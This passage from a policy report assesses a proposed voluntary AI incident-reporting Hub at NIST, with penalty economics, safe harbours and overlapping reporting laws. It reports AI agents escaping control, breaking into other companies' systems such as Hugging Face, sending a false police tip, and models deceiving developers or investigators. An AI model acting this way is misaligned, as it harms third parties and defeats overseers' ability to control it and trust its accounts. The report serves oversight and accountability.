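The chance of discovery at which reporting makes financial sense depends on the gravity part's share of the fine, not on the fine's size. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its paperwork, and the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total, so it was better off reporting if the chance of discovery was above about 2%. A factory that had saved a large sum by not installing a filter might have a gravity share of only 40%, and would need a 60% chance of discovery before reporting made financial sense.

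Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider whether some companies disclose small violations to distract regulators from large ones, but find no firm evidence of this. Lawyers do recommend being selective. Mondaq's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation Under the Trump Administration* advises companies to be "strategic" about which problems to disclose and which only to correct.

Disclosing a minor violation can still be a sign of a well-run company. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had similar inspection and violation records. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal toxic releases, such as those from ruptured tanks, than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators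 also inspected them 17% less often.

The improvement was clear only at facilities with clean recent records. Those with recent violations had 7% fewer releases after disclosing, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and inspectors did not visit them less often. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted. Their matching can't rule out other causes, though, such as a new manager deciding both to disclose old violations and to replace leaking tanks.

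The EPA also backs its audit policy with inspections. It carried out more than 14,000 inspections, record reviews and other checks in fiscal 2025, so p, the chance of being caught, is rarely zero. No federal agency routinely inspects AI developers in this way, so a Hub that offered only reduced penalties would probably receive reports comparable to GTE's disclosures about its batteries.

### Discrimination and the position of victims

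Discrimination is the hardest area for any of the four designs, because the people harmed may not know that they have a claim. Referring a report about a biased score to the Justice Department might not help them, because federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing unintentional discrimination. A state attorney general or the tenants themselves would be more likely to act if they knew about the bias.

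Requiring companies to notify victims in return for protection could make reporting far more expensive. Suppose the screening company faces a fine of $1 million, including $700,000 for gravity, and each of its 400 rejected applicants could claim $5,000. If the violation comes out, the company pays $3 million in all. If it reports and gets the gravity part waived, the cost depends on the applicants:

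| | Company need not tell applicants, and they never find out | Company must tell applicants, and all of them claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $300,000 | $2.3 million |
| Chance of discovery at which reporting becomes cheaper than silence | 10% | 77% |

The whole difference is money that the company owes to the applicants. A safe harbour that let the company keep it would certainly bring in more reports, but at the applicants' expense. Relief should therefore reduce fines but not compensation, even though few companies would then report their own discrimination to the Hub. Congress could also pause the applicants' deadline to sue from the day the company reports until the day it notifies them, so that the company gains nothing by delaying the notice.

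Complaints from applicants would be a better source, if the Hub routed them to an agency with the power to act. Accountability can also prevent harm. In one study cited by Wei and Heim, requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

A developer whose unreleased model gives a tester usable help with a pathogen may have broken no law. Reduced penalties would then hardly benefit it, and enforcers would give up little by accepting strict limits on how they could use its report. Because speed matters most, the Hub should send such a report the same day to officials who can assess a biological threat, and settle any legal questions later.

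If a user outside the company has already received the help, the police may need that person's account details. The use limit should protect the developer, not the user. Staff would also have to state how certain they were, since the user might be a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask.

Companies' promises to notify governments are an uncertain substitute. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though it cited a passage in the company's safety framework about notifying governments of the most severe risks.

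A cyber report may concern a third party that doesn't yet know it has been hacked. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that existing reporting laws are unlikely to reveal how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected by the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena think that only a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response from law enforcement, and that the government should be able to warn other vulnerable companies. The Hub should therefore make sure the victim hears about the hack promptly, whether or not an enforcement agency receives the report.

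Once the victim knows, it can call the FBI, sue the developer or publish its logs. A use limit would not restrict any of this, because it is all independent evidence. The developer would get much less protection than it would for a near miss, but the alternative is to withhold news of a break-in from the victim so that the developer feels safe reporting it.

The Hub would also need to decide when the reporting deadline starts. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September and told the police in early October. Under a 21-day deadline like the EPA's, Anthropic would probably have been on time, even though the model had sent the tip in July. A deadline that starts at discovery rewards honesty but does nothing to improve a company's monitoring. The EPA partly deals with this by starting the 21 days when any employee or agent has an objectively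 reasonable basis for suspecting a violation. The Hub's deadline should start when monitoring software raises an alarm, even if nobody reads it, because otherwise a company could gain time by ignoring its alarms.

### Safe harbours and bought immunity

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incentive may be necessary because, under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Some evidence from medicine suggests that legal protection would help. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. But physicians could say this without following through, and the survey did not measure how many more reports they sent.

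Critics of the audit policy have called it a "get out of jail free" programme. The Society of Environmental Journalists asked whether it worked better than hiring more inspectors, and whether it was acceptable to keep information about potentially serious pollution from the public. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers' other obligations would get their force from liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

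Some of this disagreement comes from using one term for two kinds of protection. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect developers from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". A developer could have that protection and still be fully liable for the harm its model caused. The objection that companies could gain immunity by reporting applies to a safe harbour that covers the incident itself. That objection is fair if the safe harbour eliminates compensation or keeps protecting a company that reports the same failure every year.

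IAPS, an AI policy research organisation, also suggests that developers that join voluntarily pay a kind of bond in advance, which they would get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. This would give them a financial reason to report incidents without excusing any harm, although somebody would still have to find out when a developer had failed to report.

A pilot seems worth trying if it starts with near misses, where the case for leniency is strongest. Wei and Heim found a consensus in the research that reporting one's own near misses should carry no punishment, since nobody was hurt. NIST couldn't run the pilot alone because it has no penalties to waive. The FTC could agree to waive its own civil penalties for two years for developers that report a near miss within 21 days and fix the cause. But the FTC could not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from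 suing, so lawyers would still advise some developers not to report.

The agencies should decide in advance what would count as failure of the pilot. They could repeat Pfaff and Sanchirico's comparison, using the incidents that developers report and those that victims, journalists and researchers discover. If outsiders keep finding AI agents inside other companies' servers while developers report only missing paperwork, the FTC should let the pilot expire.

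## How a voluntary channel fits with mandatory reporting

A pilot for near misses would run alongside laws that require some companies to report incidents. Some of these laws are already in force, and others start in January 2027. They come mainly from US states and the European Union because, as Fischer and Presta point out, no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report an escaped agent. A rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks to CISA, but in November 2026 it was still awaiting White House review.

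| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Final rule not yet issued |
| Who must report | Developers of the largest models | Large developers of such models | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Companies in critical infrastructure |
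| What | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same | Serious incidents | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| To whom | The Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if lives are at risk | State authorities, including New York's new DIGIT office | The EU's AI Office | CISA |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
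| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No automatic fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena and the Justice Department can enforce it in court |
| Near misses | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |

California's definition matters most, because New York and Illinois use essentially the same one. An event is a critical safety incident if:

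- someone steals or tampers with a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception rule can apply when nobody has been harmed. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition.

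### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below their reporting threshold, presumably because it injured nobody. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but it may not have had to. According to Fischer and Presta, the EU definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

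The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. A company's lawyers could conclude that OpenAI was investigated because it volunteered a report. That conclusion would be a little unfair to the AI Office, since the break-in was already public and OpenAI would have faced questions anyway.

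CIRCIA would not have helped much even if the rule had been in force. It makes the company under attack responsible for reporting, and Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agent it was dealing with.

A voluntary channel might have helped before the break-in. OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months earlier, according to the headline of a story linked from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). If OpenAI had noticed the probing and chosen to report it, Hub staff could have warned Hugging Face. Neither the mandatory reporting laws nor the Hub would have required that report.

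After the break-in, OpenAI published a report and allowed an outside investigation. Other cases went worse. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared findings before it finished investigating. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A known address and a form that accepts incomplete reports would fix the inbox problem, but they would do much less about a company that doesn't disclose an incident until a journalist asks about it.

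### Is reporting to the government still voluntary?

On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), relying on Axios, reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. Stan reported that the task force's leaders also warned they would not tolerate "inadequate corrective action".

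The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but Emil Michael was put in charge of the reporting process. On 12 November, Michael updated the task force on progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The administration's statement about that meeting, as Reuters reported it, included neither a draft of the standards nor a date for them.

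Reuters describes the task force as a group of advisers. Advisers can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so a developer would not have broken the law merely by ignoring the October statement. But Michael has vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. For a company that sells its models abroad, losing access to foreign customers could cost far more than any fine in the table.

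A White House memo dated 7 December told agencies to review their policies and "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" about cyber threats, according to Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. The agencies have 12 months to do this and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring for companies, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

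This could help a Hub at NIST, which would need other agencies to waive their penalties. But the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose, while the task force describes a developer's disclosure as an obligation. A developer whose agent broke into another company could therefore be unsure whether its report qualified for leniency, though the other company would find it much easier to show that its own report did.

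A report to NIST is therefore still voluntary in law, and in practice for a hospital, a university or a small start-up. The few developers that the White House watches closely do, in practice, have to tell somebody in government about a serious incident, though they may still choose whom to tell and how much to say. This pressure probably brings in more reports of incidents that would have become known anyway. It is unlikely to bring in candid accounts of near misses, because a developer that fears export controls will have a lawyer cut its report down to what it must disclose.

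NIST also can't promise that reporting to the Hub will satisfy the White House. Michael's process may require a separate report, and it is unclear which agencies will see the results. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the task force when it began, although CISA helped write the voluntary practices published later that month. If Michael's office became the only channel that companies took seriously, NIST would receive only the reports that nobody required, though it might learn the most from those.

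### What the mandatory laws miss

The reports a voluntary channel could add from large developers would mostly cover near misses and events below the mandatory thresholds. Mandatory reporting also leaves gaps in who must report. New York's duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer with $400 million would have no duty there, even if its agent caused the same harm as a larger developer's.

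Companies that deploy other developers' models usually have no duty under these AI laws either. CSET gives the example of Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down in 2023 after it reportedly gave bad eating advice to people seeking help. Such an association would be a good source of reports because it knows what happened to its users, while a developer may see only the text of the conversation.

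Openly downloadable models are even harder to cover, because a developer can't see, and so can't report, what its model does on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should therefore cover the whole supply chain, including deployers. They also argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to an agent's risk, and would instead consider the agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No law in the table requires a university to report such a discovery, but it could send the Hub a report before publishing.

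Members of the public can already report critical safety incidents to California through a channel required by SB 53, but it covers only rare and severe events. A tenant with a suspicious rejection letter would need to report it to the Hub or, preferably, to a housing agency, to which the Hub could forward the complaint.

Matias and Zhang also say that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome and documenting conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Hub staff should therefore check an agent's explanation of what it did against the logs.

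Few countries have filled these gaps. A World Internet Conference programme assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reports that fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. NIST would therefore have few foreign partners to exchange lessons with, at least at first.

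### CSET's hybrid and GovAI's seven recommendations

CSET argued in March 2024 for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could volunteer others under clear guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to report whatever they noticed. One federal authority would set minimum requirements, and other agencies could adapt them to their own fields, so that a medical report and a transport report would be comparable.

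CSET based its case for combining three kinds of reporting on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In cybersecurity, the government shifted from relying on standards towards mandates. This is good evidence that each kind of reporting fails on its own, but weaker evidence that the three work well together, because a combination could also give companies three sets of instructions and three places to send the same facts.

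The Hub would handle the voluntary and citizen reporting in CSET's plan and leave mandatory reporting to others. This division seems sensible because NIST is poorly suited to penalizing anyone for not reporting.

GovAI pointed out that the public had learned of the summer 2026 incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, victims and government evaluators, even though several places already had reporting laws. In September it made seven recommendations, mostly for changing those laws. The Hub could support each recommendation to some extent.

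| GovAI's recommendation | What a voluntary Hub could contribute |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Test a definition on volunteered cases first |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Accept such reports immediately |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Help choose the cases, but not compel evidence |
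| Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent it was | Match a victim's report with a developer's |
| Specify the data that developers must preserve | Show which missing logs most often leave a case unexplained |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting | Receive the reports, while other agencies waive penalties |
| Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share lessons across the industry | Share the lessons, but not require the fixes |

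The recommendation on training and evaluation addresses doubt about whether the EU's AI Act covers such testing. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research excludes it. If they are right, many of the summer's escapes fell outside the strictest law in the table. The Next Web reported on the EU's powers and inquiries in August and October.

Making near-miss reporting compulsory is more debatable. A duty to report all of the tens of thousands of odd episodes under examination in September would overwhelm the agency that received them. But if reporting were entirely voluntary, companies could stay silent about the most alarming near misses. A narrow duty would be better. Developers could be required to report any case in which an agent reached a system outside the company without permission, whether or not it did damage, and could report the rest voluntarily. Within a year or two, reports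 to the Hub would show whether that line was in the right place.

### The bills before Congress

Moran's bill has the clearest incident reporting terms of the frontier AI bills, with a seven-day deadline for notifying the Commerce Secretary. The Ross bill's voluntary database would record only flaws.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

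NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so all three would weaken the argument that a report to NIST goes to somebody who can't punish the reporter. Suppose a developer told the Hub that its unreleased model gave expert help with a pathogen. Under Schiff's bill, the developer would need approval to release the model, and the official deciding might work for the same Secretary as the Hub's staff. Moran's bill raises a similar problem. NIST could still keep its files separate, much as NASA keeps pilots' names from the FAA, but NASA and the FAA are in different parts of the government. A Hub statute would have to forbid the new regulator from opening the files, except in the emergencies and other cases Congress specified.

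The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, making incidents harder to hide, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In October, a House Democrat proposed a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). More liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it also makes it riskier for them to write candid reports that plaintiffs can obtain. Congress would need to decide on liability and reporting together.

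Any of these bills that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, so the sponsors may well reintroduce their bills with better prospects, though the President would still have to sign them.

### One report for several duties

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that an escaped agent has shut down a hospital's computers and that patients have been hurt as a result. The hospital discovers it at the same time. If the CIRCIA rule is in force by then and covers the hospital, they face these deadlines:

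| Deadline | Who must report, and to whom |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March | The developer to a suitable authority under California's law, if anyone is still in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | The developer to New York and Illinois, and the hospital to CISA |
| Tuesday 16 March | The developer to California's Office of Emergency Services |

The EU might expect a report too. Its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The White House wants to know immediately. The Hub would have no deadline, so a busy company would report to it last, if at all.

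A common form would help most in the first three days, when the engineers who understand the incident are also trying to stop it. The developer could enter the basic facts once, and software could send a copy to each authority the developer selected. Longer questions about causes could wait. The developer, not Hub staff, should choose the recipients, because automatic forwarding would turn every voluntary report into a notice to regulators.

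An unusual provision in California's law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then comply with that instead. If NIST published a suitable standard and California designated it, a developer could meet its state reporting duty through a federal channel. The standard would no longer be voluntary for that developer, though, because failing to meet it would break California law.

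CIRCIA is less flexible. It lets a company skip the report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another federal agency in a similar time, but only if a law, regulation or contract requires that other report. A voluntary report to NIST wouldn't count, so the hospital would have to report twice unless Congress changed the law.

A shared form also creates a confidentiality problem. California must be able to use a compulsory report against a company that broke the law, while the Hub would promise that nobody could use a voluntary report that way. If one document served both purposes, either the state would lose its evidence or the developer would lose its protection. The software should therefore create two records. One would contain the compulsory answers, with only the protection that state law gives them, and the other would contain the extra details the developer volunteered,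 with the Hub's protection.

### Can a voluntary report start a legal clock?

A report to NIST would not by itself count as notice to California or New York, but it would be dated evidence of what the company knew. Suppose a developer tells the Hub on 1 March that an agent left its test environment, with no known harm. On 20 March it learns that the agent also interfered with a medical device and injured a patient. Counting from 20 March, California's 15-day reporting period ends on 4 April. A state lawyer might argue that the developer discovered the incident on 1 March, so the period ended on 16 March.

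The developer should win that argument, because the loss of control became a critical safety incident only when it caused an injury. But a cautious lawyer could avoid the argument by not writing to the Hub on 1 March, and the Hub would not get the warning. Congress could prevent this with a rule that a voluntary report doesn't prove that a company had discovered a reportable incident. The rule should not protect a company that already knew about the injury and left it out of the report.

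Companies could wrongly assume that reporting an incident to NIST satisfies their mandatory reporting duties. The Hub's receipt should state that the report does not satisfy any other reporting duty, unless an agreement with the relevant authority provides otherwise. It could also list the laws most likely to apply and their deadlines, which might especially help start-ups without a compliance department.

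### The fear of displacement

Some people who want binding rules worry that a voluntary channel would become an excuse not to have them. A company could point to its voluntary reports and argue that mandatory reporting would be redundant. A government that disliked regulation could make the same argument. The White House task force began by discussing a reporting process but no new rules.

Cybersecurity provides mixed evidence on whether voluntary reporting holds back mandatory reporting. Congress encouraged voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats in 2015, and this did not stop it from mandating incident reporting through CIRCIA in 2022. But more than six years passed between the two laws, and the rule implementing CIRCIA was still unfinished more than four years later. It is hard to know how much of that delay the voluntary system caused, if any. Advocates of mandatory AI reporting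 could reasonably object to a similar delay, which would last until 2037.

A voluntary system does more direct damage if Congress uses it as a reason to restrict other laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects to a Senate proposal that would limit both the liability of major technology firms and states' power to enforce the law against them (EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*). A Hub bill with similar terms would probably leave the public worse off, because reporting a fatal loss of control, which California requires, would become voluntary.

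Congress can avoid this by stating in the Hub's statute that it leaves every federal and state reporting duty intact. It could also require NIST to publish each year how many reports described events just below a mandatory threshold and what kinds of failure they involved. If the Hub received 200 reports of agents entering other companies' systems while California, New York and Illinois received none under their laws, legislators would have good evidence that the thresholds were too high. They could learn much less from a low number, because companies might have chosen not to report.
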